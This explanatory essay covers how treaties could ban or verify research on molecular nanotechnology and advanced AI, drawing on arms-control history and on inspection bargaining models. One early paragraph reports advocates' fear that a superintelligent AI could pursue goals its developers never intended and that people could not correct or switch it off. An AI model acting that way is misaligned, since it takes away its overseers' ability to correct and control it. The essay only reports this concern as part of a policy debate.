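# Banning nanotechnology and AI research by treaty: verification, inspection rights and why states resist them

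## What would a research ban forbid, and where have treaties drawn the line?

A research ban forbids people to find out how to build something. In most arms control agreements, governments promise not to build, test or use a weapon, but their scientists remain free to study it. Some writers on technological risk think that intervening at that stage would be too late for an advanced form of nanotechnology and for artificial intelligence (AI) far beyond the human level. They want governments to stop the research by international agreement before anyone learns how to build them.

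A research ban would need verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether each party complies. Governments have decades of practice in verifying limits on missiles, warheads and poison gas, but very little in verifying limits on research, partly because the treaties they have signed do not restrict it.

### The two technologies

Nanotechnology is the study and engineering of structures between 0.1 and 100 nanometres in size. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a DNA molecule is about two nanometres wide. Most of the field is materials science, chemistry and electronics. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), the physicist Jürgen Altmann listed disk-drive heads, catalysts and cosmetics among the field's first products.

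The engineer K. Eric Drexler set out a much more ambitious proposal, molecular nanotechnology, in the 1980s. It centres on the assembler, a programmable molecular machine that would take building blocks from its surroundings and place them with atomic precision. Ribosomes in living cells do something similar when they follow a genetic code to string amino acids into proteins. With the right program, an assembler could also copy itself, and the copies could do the same. Thirty doublings would turn one machine into about a billion, which would then switch to making the intended product.

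The chemist Richard Smalley wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were impossible, and Drexler and his colleagues published a rebuttal. Altmann thought the exchange settled little. He argued that people should treat such nanobots as possible in principle, since nobody had shown that they would break a law of nature.

Advocates of a ban fear the harm that self-copying machines could do. Drexler warned that a state with replicating assemblers could quickly build advanced weapons in great numbers, or wage a sort of germ warfare with machines. Advocates also fear an accident in which replicators escape and nobody can stop them multiplying.

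Today's AI consists mainly of large neural networks, which companies train on enormous quantities of text, images and code using a great deal of processing power, or compute. The strongest systems write software and carry out long technical tasks with little supervision. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Advocates of a ban fear that developers would lose control of an ASI. Training gives developers only imperfect control over the goals a system ends up pursuing, and people might be unable to correct or switch off a system much more capable than they are. Some advocates expect human extinction to follow. They also fear that one government or company could keep control of an ASI and use it to dominate everyone else.

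Nanotechnology and AI research already produce useful things that nobody proposes to outlaw, such as catalysts and translation software. The feared products are a small and so far unbuilt part of each field. A research ban would have to separate forbidden experiments from permitted ones in the same discipline, even though both may use the same instruments, staff and computers. Arms controllers call such things "dual use" because they serve both permitted and forbidden purposes.

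### From the laboratory to the field

Altmann (2017), in *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control*, listed the stages of a weapon's life as research, development, testing, acquisition, use, modernisation and retirement. Acquisition covers both production and deployment with the armed forces. He defined preventive arms control as a ban or limit that takes effect before acquisition.

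Outsiders can gather more evidence at each stage from research to deployment. Basic research needs a few people, some instruments and a computer, and it changes nothing outside the building that a satellite could photograph. Development brings larger teams, unusual purchases and prototypes, but still happens mostly indoors. Testing is usually detectable, since a missile has to fly and a bomb has to explode. Production takes factories and steady flows of material, and deployment takes bases, crews and exercises. American Corona satellites photographed the same site at Yur'ya in mid-1961 and mid-1962, and the second picture showed a Soviet missile complex under construction.

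The Pentagon classifies its research spending by stage, so its budget shows how far along a new technology is. Code 6.1 is basic research, 6.2 is applied research and 6.3 is advanced technology development, with work on specific products coming later. In the 2003 budget request, Altmann found $96 million for military nanotechnology under 6.1, $105 million under 6.2 and 6.3 combined, and nothing at later stages. A treaty that restricted weapons only from field testing onward would have covered little or none of this work.

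Nanotechnology research was hard to identify even in the published US defence budget. Altmann went through 423 pages of budget papers from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, and counted 36 of its 313 programmes as nanotechnology in a narrow sense and 51 more in a broad one. The narrow group had a budget of $468 million, while officials put DARPA's nanotechnology spending at $101 million. He thought his own total was too high, because many programmes mixed nanotechnology with other work, and he called his sorting "somewhat arbitrary". Another $288 million went to classified programmes that he could not sort. An inspector enforcing a research ban would also struggle to define what counts, and would get less cooperation.

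The chain also fits some technologies badly. A state that knows how to build a missile still needs years and factories to produce one. With AI, the training run that answers the research question can also produce the finished system, and copying that system costs almost nothing. Writing about 3-D printing, biotechnology and other new fields, Altmann made the related point that several of them might let people use downloaded software to produce dangerous things in small, inconspicuous facilities. Advocates of research bans see this as a reason to move the prohibition to an earlier stage, where compliance is hardest to check.

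### The tools of verification

Governments have a small set of tools for checking compliance with treaties. One is national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence equipment. A state can use them without the other side's permission, and they work best for detecting large objects and events that produce strong signals.

A declaration is a state's formal account of its relevant sites, materials and activities. Inspectors then check that account through routine inspections of the declared sites. A state that cheats will presumably leave the site involved off its list, so some treaties add the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, at another party's request. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the challenged state has no right to refuse. However, rules known as managed access let it protect secrets unrelated to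 the treaty while the inspectors still get an answer to their question. Staff may cover equipment, log off computers or limit a chemical analysis to checking whether a banned substance is present.

Inspectors need more intrusive access to verify limits on smaller systems. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave them a permanent presence at missile production plants. Altmann wrote that for still smaller systems, they would have to enter barracks, laboratories and company premises, where they could take samples. He called this a dilemma because, without reliable checks, each side suspects the other of cheating and gains a motive to cheat too, but the checks may expose weaknesses in the forces being inspected.

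### What the treaties forbid

The promises in the main weapons treaties turn on a handful of verbs.

| Treaty | What parties promise not to do | Position of research |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | States without nuclear weapons: receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire them | Not among the verbs; a separate article protects peaceful nuclear research |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Develop, produce, stockpile, otherwise acquire or retain | Not among the verbs |
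| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use | Expressly allowed for peaceful and protective purposes, with limits on quantity |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Carry out any nuclear explosion | Outside the treaty unless it involves an explosion |

None of the four treaties lists "research" among the forbidden acts. The biological weapons convention came closest, since a British draft of 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing the weapons, but negotiators dropped that clause before the final text. The convention bans developing the weapons but doesn't define "develop", and it allows parties to hold germs and toxins only of types and in quantities that peaceful uses justify. The same experiment can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. A ban on ASI research would be stricter in kind, because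 its advocates object to anyone learning how to build it, whatever the purpose.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also sets quantity thresholds. A laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research or medicine without declaring them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is unclear about what counts as "manufacture". William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that the word covered building a prototype bomb or parts usable only in a bomb. Both examples involve hardware, which a theoretical study would not produce.

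The nuclear test ban has the clearest line, because a worldwide network of seismic, underwater, infrasound and radioactivity sensors can detect an explosion. It also leaves the most room for research. Altmann warned that much better computer models might give weapon designers enough confidence to build new warheads without testing them, while their governments still formally complied with the treaty.

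### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over the boundary between research and development more thoroughly for missile defence than in any of these cases. They signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on 26 May 1972, and the US Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. The treaty was based on the reasoning that each side refrained from nuclear attack because it could not escape retaliation, so a nationwide shield would weaken that restraint and push the other side to build more missiles.

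The ABM Treaty allowed a few fixed defences on land. In Article V, reproduced in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, each party undertook "not to develop, test, or deploy" systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. The treaty provided no inspectors. Compliance rested on national technical means and a joint commission for complaints, according to the reference entry *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

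The Senate Armed Services Committee held hearings on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty from 6 June to 25 July 1972, under the title *Military implications of treaty on limitations of anti-ballistic missile systems*. Senators asked what "develop" meant, since the word might cover a scientist working with a laser at a laboratory bench. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, told the committee that the prohibition began when a prototype or a breadboard model (a rough working assembly of parts) left the laboratory for field testing. Development and testing inside the laboratory were still allowed. Smith said an important reason was that national technical means would have trouble detecting the early stages of development. He added that the Soviet delegation understood the word in the same way.

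The negotiators thus limited roughly the work that each side could observe the other doing. They left out laboratory work because they had no means of seeing it, though they did not claim it was harmless. A promise that neither side could check would have caused the suspicion that the treaty was supposed to reduce. A research ban would have to cover the laboratory work they left out.

The definition was disputed after March 1983, when President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to find out whether a partly space-based defence could stop a missile attack. *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) describes two readings of the treaty that then competed in Washington. On the traditional reading, Article V covered every space-based system, whatever its technology, and research was unrestricted. On the broad reading,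 which the administration put forward in October 1985, the ban on development and testing covered only the kinds of system that existed in 1972, so newer devices could be tested in space. De Tar thought the broad reading was a mistake that would destroy the treaty. Senator Sam Nunn disputed the administration's account of what senators had heard in 1972, in a 1987 report covered by the Los Angeles Times (*Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*).

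Supporters of the broad reading also had a practical argument. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a statement in the Congressional Record of May 1987, argued that the narrow reading would reduce SDI to "an endless, wasteful research program" and eventually choke it off. This is a fair description of how a limit on testing works, since scientists can keep learning but at some point cannot find out whether the device performs.

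### One word at Reykjavik

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Iceland in October 1986. By the last session, on the afternoon of 12 October, they were discussing eliminating all strategic nuclear weapons by 1996, and at one point all nuclear weapons. The American record is the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), and the Soviet record is the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986).

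Gorbachev's draft would have required both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. During that time they could research and test space components of missile defence in laboratories but could not test them in space. Reagan accepted the ten years, but his draft permitted whatever "research, development and testing" the treaty allowed and left out the restriction to laboratories. When Gorbachev asked whether the omission was deliberate, Reagan said it was.

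Neither Reagan nor Gorbachev wanted to ban research. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said his side would require only that it stay in the laboratory, and Gorbachev offered to count mock-ups and prototypes as laboratory work. Reagan replied that research starts in the laboratory but that "you must go outdoors" to try out the results. He had also promised Americans that he would not give up SDI, and he expected his supporters to treat the word "laboratory" as a surrender. Gorbachev feared that the Soviet Union would scrap its missiles while the Americans spent ten years perfecting a shield in orbit. He said Moscow would call him a fool. Reagan asked him not to throw away an agreement over one word, Gorbachev answered that it was a matter of principle, and the meeting broke up.

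In the National Security Archive transcript, Gorbachev offers to sign within two minutes if Reagan will ban *tests* in space, but in the State Department version of the same offer he wants to ban *research* in space. Either a speaker, an interpreter or a note-taker replaced one word with the other, in a conversation that was failing over the line between research and testing.

Neither record shows anyone proposing to send inspectors into a laboratory. The Soviet clause did not require it, since each side could hope to observe the other's tests in orbit. So even the stricter of the two proposals confined research without forbidding any of it, and left work inside laboratories alone. The limits may also have hindered the American programme less than Reagan supposed. Jack Matlock, who was on his staff, later argued that the programme was still at too early a stage for them to have much effect.

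Some people later tried to replace the disputed word with something measurable. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Gorbachev suggested in April 1987 that experts from both countries agree on a list of devices that neither would put into space during the research. A working group in Geneva was already supposed to settle which activities the treaty permitted, but it made no progress while the United States officially held to the broad reading. The Clinton administration returned to the traditional reading in 1993. On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty.

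## What bans on nanotechnology were proposed, and how would they be checked?

The missile negotiators of 1972 did not restrict laboratory work because they could not see it. Around 2000, a few writers proposed limits on nanotechnology that would cover laboratory work. They disagreed about how much to forbid, and most wrote less about checking compliance than about the danger.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

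The best-known proposal came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. His magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three might copy themselves. Joy also expected individuals and small groups to be able to use these technologies, since they would need only knowledge and not the rare materials and guarded information that nuclear weapons had required.

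Joy called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He did not list these kinds. He hoped people would first agree on what they wanted from technology and then see what to give up.

Joy thought that verifying such a ban would be difficult but possible. He argued that a ban becomes harder to verify as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. Nuclear technology in 1945 was a fairly easy case by that standard, because its military and commercial uses were reasonably separate, bomb tests were conspicuous, and instruments could easily detect radioactivity. Governments could also keep the weapons research inside national laboratories such as Los Alamos.

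None of this holds for the newer fields. Companies would pursue them for profit in many places, and the same work would serve both civilian and military ends. Joy concluded that enforcement would require a system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. Inspectors would have to work in cyberspace as well as in buildings, since ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely. He expected strong resistance from people who would lose privacy and from firms that would have to reveal trade secrets. He suggested new legal protections for intellectual property to make that disclosure tolerable. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so would badly hurt them personally.

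Whistleblowers matter a great deal in this scheme, because a colleague may know the purpose of an experiment that looks innocent to an inspector. But Joy did not explain how the new protection for trade secrets would work, and his model, the Biological Weapons Convention, was weaker than he implied because it has no inspectors. Negotiators were drafting a protocol to add them when he wrote, but they stopped in 2001.

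### Howard's two treaties

Sean Howard, the editor of the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, put Joy's concern into treaty language. *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (Howard, 2002) called for an "Inner Space Treaty" covering atoms and molecules. Howard wrote two drafts because he thought governments had to choose between regulating nanotechnology and abolishing it.

The milder draft follows the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 almost clause by clause. States could engineer matter at the atomic scale for peaceful purposes but could not develop, test or deploy nanotechnological weapons. They would tell the UN Secretary-General, as far as practicable, where they were working and what they had found. Any party could inspect another's facilities if it opened its own and gave reasonable notice.

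Howard adapted the inspection clause from a rule about stations on the Moon, where there would be few sites to visit. He conceded that nanotechnology, like advanced biochemistry, involves vastly more facilities. Advance notice is also a bigger weakness on Earth, because a laboratory can move samples and files in an afternoon.

The stricter draft forbids all nanotechnological "exploration and engineering", by governments or anyone else, for any purpose. A new Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would run the verification system, and states would have to tell it about any research they discovered or suspected. Its challenge inspections would cover sites with a nanotechnology programme and sites that no other body monitored. States could complain about malicious requests, and the organisation could refer violators to the UN Security Council. Howard did not write the verification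 annex that was meant to contain the technical details.

A ban this wide would have stopped much ordinary science. Howard cited a definition of nanotechnology that covers everything below 100 nanometres, about the size of a transistor in a 2005 computer chip. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded to prepare society for molecular nanotechnology, objected to this breadth. Its *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, a short notice of Howard's article, commented that an enforceable version would essentially halt all scientific and technological advance.

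Under Joy's rule of proportion, though, a total ban is the easiest to verify, because inspectors would have no permitted nanotechnology to confuse with the forbidden kind. A narrower ban spares more of the useful research but is harder to verify. Howard offered both drafts only to start a debate and saw no realistic prospect of early negotiations.

### The ETC Group's moratorium

The ETC Group, a campaign organisation based in Winnipeg, took up nanotechnology out of concern about health and poverty. It first called for a moratorium in the summer of 2002. The Kurzweil Library's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials* (2002) reports that the group wanted to stop commercial production of new nanomaterials, citing claims that nanoparticles were turning up in the livers of research animals. ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) repeated the demand in January 2003 and added that molecular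 manufacturing must not proceed, "even in the laboratory", until society had understood and assessed it. In April, ETC Group (2003) also asked governments to suspend laboratory use of synthetic nanoparticles.

The group wanted governments to negotiate an International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies, but its recommendations included no inspectors. Semiconductor Digest reported that the convention, not the moratoriums, was the group's highest priority. In a later statement, *Nanotech* (2004), the group asked for an international body that could accept or reject technologies and their products. Developers would have to show that a technology was safe before introducing it. Such a rule can work for companies, which have to come forward to sell their products, but not for a covert weapons laboratory, which would never apply for approval.

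ETC Group reported that one company, Veeco, had almost 90 per cent of the world market for high-resolution atomic force microscopes, which let researchers image and handle matter at the scale of molecules. A basic one cost about $175,000. Inspectors could also have tried to check a ban by asking Veeco where its microscopes went, but the company would have named a long list of ordinary laboratories. In France alone, the national research organisation had programmes on nanoparticles and nanostructured materials at about 60 physics and chemistry laboratories. ETC Group used the sales figures only to compare research capacity between countries.

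### Gubrud's arms race and Altmann's limits

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had already examined the military side in a 1997 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Like Drexler, he expected states with assemblers to arm quickly, and he argued that each rival would then fear being the second to start. A treaty that only capped the number of weapons would leave states able to arm quickly, and Gubrud doubted that they would long hold their forces far below what they could cheaply build. He wanted arms control and verification combined with collective security, but warned that such arrangements would tend to collapse if states kept threatening each other with force.

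Gubrud and Altmann wrote a paper in 2002 on the need for preventive control. Altmann then worked out specific limits, using a four-step method. He first examines what a technology could do, and then how armed forces would use it. Next he judges the result by three groups of criteria: its effect on existing treaties and the laws of war, its effect on military stability, and the danger to people, the environment and society. Finally, he designs a limit and a way to verify it.

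Altmann proposed a ban on nearly all small mobile machines, civilian as well as military, because of the dangers of very small robots. Nanotechnology could shrink sensors, motors and computers enough to make robots the size of insects. Armed forces could plant these robots inside an opponent's command posts before a war began, ready to strike on a signal. Both sides would then have a reason to attack early, and terrorists might obtain the robots too.

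He based it on two features that anyone can see, mobility and size. He ignored the robot's software, its degree of autonomy and even whether it carried a weapon, because an inspector could not easily establish any of these. A size threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 metres would be large enough for inspectors to judge by eye. It would also force no army to scrap existing equipment, because the crewless weapons already in service were more than a metre long.

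He made similar choices elsewhere. For battlefield sensors, he chose a minimum size because he thought limits on what they detect or how fast they transmit would be hard to agree on and verify. For larger armed robots, he wrote "without crew" instead of "autonomous" because an army could secretly convert a remote-controlled vehicle to run by itself.

| Area | Proposed limit | What inspectors would look at |
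|---|---|---|
| Distributed sensors | No self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 cm | Equipment at military sites, test grounds, institutes and firms, with magnifiers |
| New conventional weapons | No metal-free small arms or munitions; no missiles below 0.2 to 0.5 m | Weapons at military and police sites, test grounds and factories |
| Implants and body manipulation | Ten-year moratorium on non-medical uses | Medical facilities and surgery records; interviews with staff and possible recipients |
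| Armed autonomous systems | No reusable armed mobile systems without crew | Vehicles from a few metres away; manoeuvres, development projects and test areas |
| Very small robots | No mobile artificial systems below 0.2 to 0.5 m, with narrow exceptions | Military sites, industry, police agencies, research institutes and biology laboratories, with portable microscopes |
| Small satellites and launchers | No space weapons; licences and numerical limits for small satellites | Objects in orbit, by radar and telescope; satellites before launch |
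| New chemical and biological weapons | Keep both conventions and clarify that they cover nanotechnological agents | Chemical sites under the existing rules; pharmaceutical laboratories under a new protocol |

Altmann wanted his bans to begin at the development stage, except in the last row, where he relied on existing conventions. Inspectors would therefore enter some research buildings. In biology laboratories, for example, they would look for insects or rats fitted with electronics to steer them.

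If governments refused to ban armed robots, he wanted them at least to agree that a human must decide on each use of a weapon. He acknowledged that verifying this rule was "practically not feasible", because an army could easily change the software after an inspection, and reading the code inside a weapon would be too intrusive for any state to accept. He still thought the rule worth having, since most of the laws of war cannot be verified in advance either, and people judge compliance after the event.

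Altmann's limits barely restrict basic research. His inspectors would look for finished or half-finished objects, so a team could study molecular machinery for years without building anything the limits cover. A free-moving replicator would fall under the ban on small robots once someone began to develop it, but a stationary assembler would not. In relying on visual inspection, Altmann also assumed that robots smaller than about a millimetre would remain impractical for some time. He still expected armed forces to resist inspections this intense.

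Altmann chose prohibitions that avoid Joy's problem of telling forbidden from legitimate work. His system is much easier to check than relinquishment, but it would not prevent anyone from acquiring the knowledge that Joy feared.

### The case against relinquishment

Drexler had discussed a halt to research well before Joy, in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He argued that a country that stopped would leave the breakthrough to others, and that a worldwide ban would be extremely hard to verify. In a passage that Howard quotes, Drexler wrote that devastating the Earth with bombs would take masses of exotic hardware and rare isotopes, but a single speck made of ordinary elements could be enough if it replicated. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, but inspectors checking a ban on replicators would have no comparable material to track.

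The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Max More also opposed broad relinquishment. They argued that it would bind careful researchers, drive the work underground to less scrupulous people, and deprive the world of the medical and economic benefits. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a policy group, took a similar line in its reply to the ETC Group, *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003), which condemned a halt to all nanotechnology research and development. The ETC Group's report had asked only for a pause in commercial production and in work on molecular manufacturing.

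The strength of the underground argument depends on who could build an assembler. Joy assumed that small groups would need only knowledge, which counts against his own remedy because no inspectorate could find every such group. Howard replied that terrorists could get such weapons only by stealing from the base of knowledge and equipment that governments and companies were building. Altmann agreed that such groups were unlikely to develop the weapons themselves, so limits among the advanced states would also restrict everyone else.

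Gubrud thought the first assembler would take a multibillion-dollar programme with as many teams as a country could muster. An effort of that size would be hard to hide completely. But he expected the cost to fall steeply, so countries that couldn't afford a crash programme might not be far behind. If he was right, a ban would be easiest to enforce in the early years, when few people see a need for it. The argument that a ban would drive research underground would grow stronger as the technology matured.

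The critics' case also depended on a defence that worked. According to Howard, Drexler and Kurzweil believed that people could contain the danger if they pursued nanotechnology vigorously enough to understand it. Drexler proposed an "active shield", a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy answered that the shield might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body, and that developing such defences would be at least as dangerous as the threat. Neither could test his view, because the machines did not exist. Altmann reviewed the likely weapons and countermeasures and found no sign that defence would have the advantage.

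Altmann thought the United States could hold back on military nanotechnology for a considerable time without facing a technological threat, because it was spending between four and ten times as much on it as the rest of the world combined. He saw this restraint as a way to buy time for a treaty. The argument depends on a large lead, so it would not reassure two nearly level rivals who feared falling behind.

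Some of the critics accepted a narrow form of relinquishment. The Foresight Institute and a sister organisation drew up guidelines for developers of molecular nanotechnology. Their central rule was that nobody should build replicators able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Kurzweil endorsed that rule, so he and Joy disagreed only about how much to give up. But the guidelines were voluntary and came with no inspectors, so the objection that only careful developers would obey a ban applies to them even more strongly.

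Hidden laboratories are also a problem for deterrence, the usual alternative to a ban, because states need a rough idea of each other's strength to deter each other. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology risk governance to include weapons* reproduces the summary of a July 2006 workshop, which warned that military nanotechnology is so difficult to verify that an arms race in it would lack the clear point of stability that the nuclear arms race had.

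### What became of the proposals

Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that copies itself. Researchers have built simpler things. In 1990, two IBM scientists spelled the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms, and the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three designers of molecular machines. Those machines are parts such as shuttles and rotors, and cannot build arbitrary products from instructions.

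No government has proposed a treaty against research on molecular nanotechnology. Howard pointed out that the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-backed negotiating forum in Geneva, had put new weapons of mass destruction on its agenda in 1978, but that the item had been dormant ever since. Nobody has built an assembler, which weakens the case for urgency and also means that nobody has tested any of the schemes for checking a ban.

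Armed robots have developed much faster. When Altmann wrote in 2005, most armies had none, and he noted that his ban would require the United States to stop mounting Hellfire missiles on its Predator drones. Armed drones were already spreading when governments began discussing limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have since used them in very large numbers, and many of the quadcopters flown there measure less than half a metre across. Altmann chose his size threshold so that no army would have to give up a weapon it already had, but the ban would now cover weapons in use.

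## Why do states refuse inspectors in military laboratories?

In his 2005 study, Altmann expected armed forces to resist the inspections that his bans needed. Civil societies already let officials check safety at work, enforce environmental rules, audit accounts and investigate crimes. To control small and widespread technologies, states would have to give international inspectors similar powers. Altmann thought this was conceivable in the civilian sector, although companies would fear for their commercial secrets.

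Armed forces have a stronger objection, because they prepare for war by keeping secrets and exploiting new technology. A military laboratory may lose much of its value once a rival knows what it has found, whereas a chemical plant can go on making its product after a safety inspection. Altmann concluded that if only intense inspection could contain the new dangers, and if such inspection would stop armed forces from doing their job, then national armed forces could no longer reliably provide security. He hoped that states would respond by strengthening international law and moving step by step towards an international monopoly of legitimate force.

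However, states do not always put secrecy first. The United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to missile plants in the late 1980s, and many countries let inspectors into their nuclear plants. An explanation of why states refuse inspectors must also account for why they sometimes admit them.

### Transparency against security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states refuse inspections that could make arms control possible. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limit their arms. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is that each side fears the other will cheat, but a state could remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors.

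In one mathematical model, two states bargain over a dispute in many rounds. One, the arming state, can secretly invest in a new weapon. The other, the monitoring state, can respond with sanctions, air strikes, war or weapons of its own. In each round the arming state also decides whether to admit inspectors. Inspectors are more likely than spies and satellites alone to detect a forbidden programme, but they may also learn where the arming state is weak, which would help the monitoring state in a war.

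A deal has to meet two conditions. The first is that cheating must not pay, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. With slightly simplified symbols, it is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to build the weapon costs k and succeeds with probability λ in any round, and G is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than if the other side caught and punished it. The left-hand side is what a state risks losing if it cheats. S is the extra value that the deal creates, and the bracket is the chance that the other side finds out, either because the weapon works and becomes known or because monitors detect a failed attempt, which they do with probability τ. The factor δ discounts future gains and losses. If a state could build the weapon quickly, or if the weapon would greatly change the balance of power,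 τ must be higher and monitors therefore need more access.

The second condition, the security requirement, limits how much access inspectors can have. They must not learn so much that the monitoring state would be better off attacking or building its own weapons than keeping the deal. If the first condition requires more access than the second allows, no deal is possible.

In the model, the two states could always make a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect detection, the monitoring state would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as it would have done without a treaty. It would lose nothing by trying a deal, and both sides would save money until any cheating occurred. Deals that need inspectors therefore fail in this model because the monitoring state cannot credibly promise to ignore the other things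 it learns.

### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are invented and simplify the model further. Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 40 if it is caught. When inspectors detect 20 per cent of cheating, the expected gain (80 per cent of 10) and the expected loss (20 per cent of 40) are both 8, so detection must reach 20 per cent to deter cheating. Suppose also that detection and the loss of secrets both rise in proportion to inspectors' access.

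If full access to a site would detect 80 per cent of cheating, inspectors need only a quarter of that access. If it would detect only 25 per cent, perhaps because forbidden and permitted experiments look alike, inspectors need four fifths.

The inspected state gains 10 from mutual restraint and would lose secrets worth 20 under full access, so it tolerates at most half that access. It can accept the first deal, under which it loses secrets worth 5. It would lose secrets worth 16 under the second, so it refuses, even if it does not intend to cheat.

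### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on three periods, including the years after the Gulf War of 1991, when United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction while the United States encouraged Saddam Hussein's opponents to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstruction involved sites connected with Saddam's safety, such as his palaces and the Special Security Office, which guarded him and was also responsible for concealing weapons programmes. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

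Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have let inspectors in and the two countries would have avoided the war. This assumes that Washington wanted Saddam gone mainly because of the weapons. If it had other reasons, even complete access might not have prevented the war.

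Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit large warships without inspectors, since a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the shipyard. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain opposed inspection because it could expose British weakness. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had dwindled to a "dangerously low level". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

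In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors checking a ban on intermediate-range missiles should be able to go anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept their own proposal either. Later talks succeeded with a narrower proposal. Inspectors would watch one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet political leaders also came to believe that their generals objected to inspectors mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

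The three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that scholars should ask whether adversaries are willing to negotiate at all before they consider how to verify an agreement.

Politics also plays a larger part in Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, which counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She argues that political upheaval inside a rival state can make an intrusive treaty more likely, because a government that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less sure. A deal is then worth the risk, but only with strong inspections. Her opening example is the 1987 missile treaty, which her earlier paper with Coe explained mainly by better inspection methods. The political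 upheaval and the improvement in inspection methods occurred in the same few years, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

### Which technologies are hardest to inspect?

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, asked how the trade-off varies between technologies. They rated each technology on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on the technology's physical features, how engineers develop it, where and how states deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and the cost of each additional unit.

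*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates both scales, distinguishability and integration, with a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector has to look closely to find out which, so low distinguishability increases the access a treaty needs. The building may also contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons, so high integration increases the damage each visit can do.

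Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Some changed character over time, so there were 29 cases in total. They rated each case high or low on both scales and compared the ratings with the record of negotiations.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements with few problems over inspection. | 16 cases, including warships and combat aircraft. States often reached agreements, but relied on their own intelligence or tightly restricted inspections. |
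| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States reached some agreements by narrowing their scope or accepting intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. States reached one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. |

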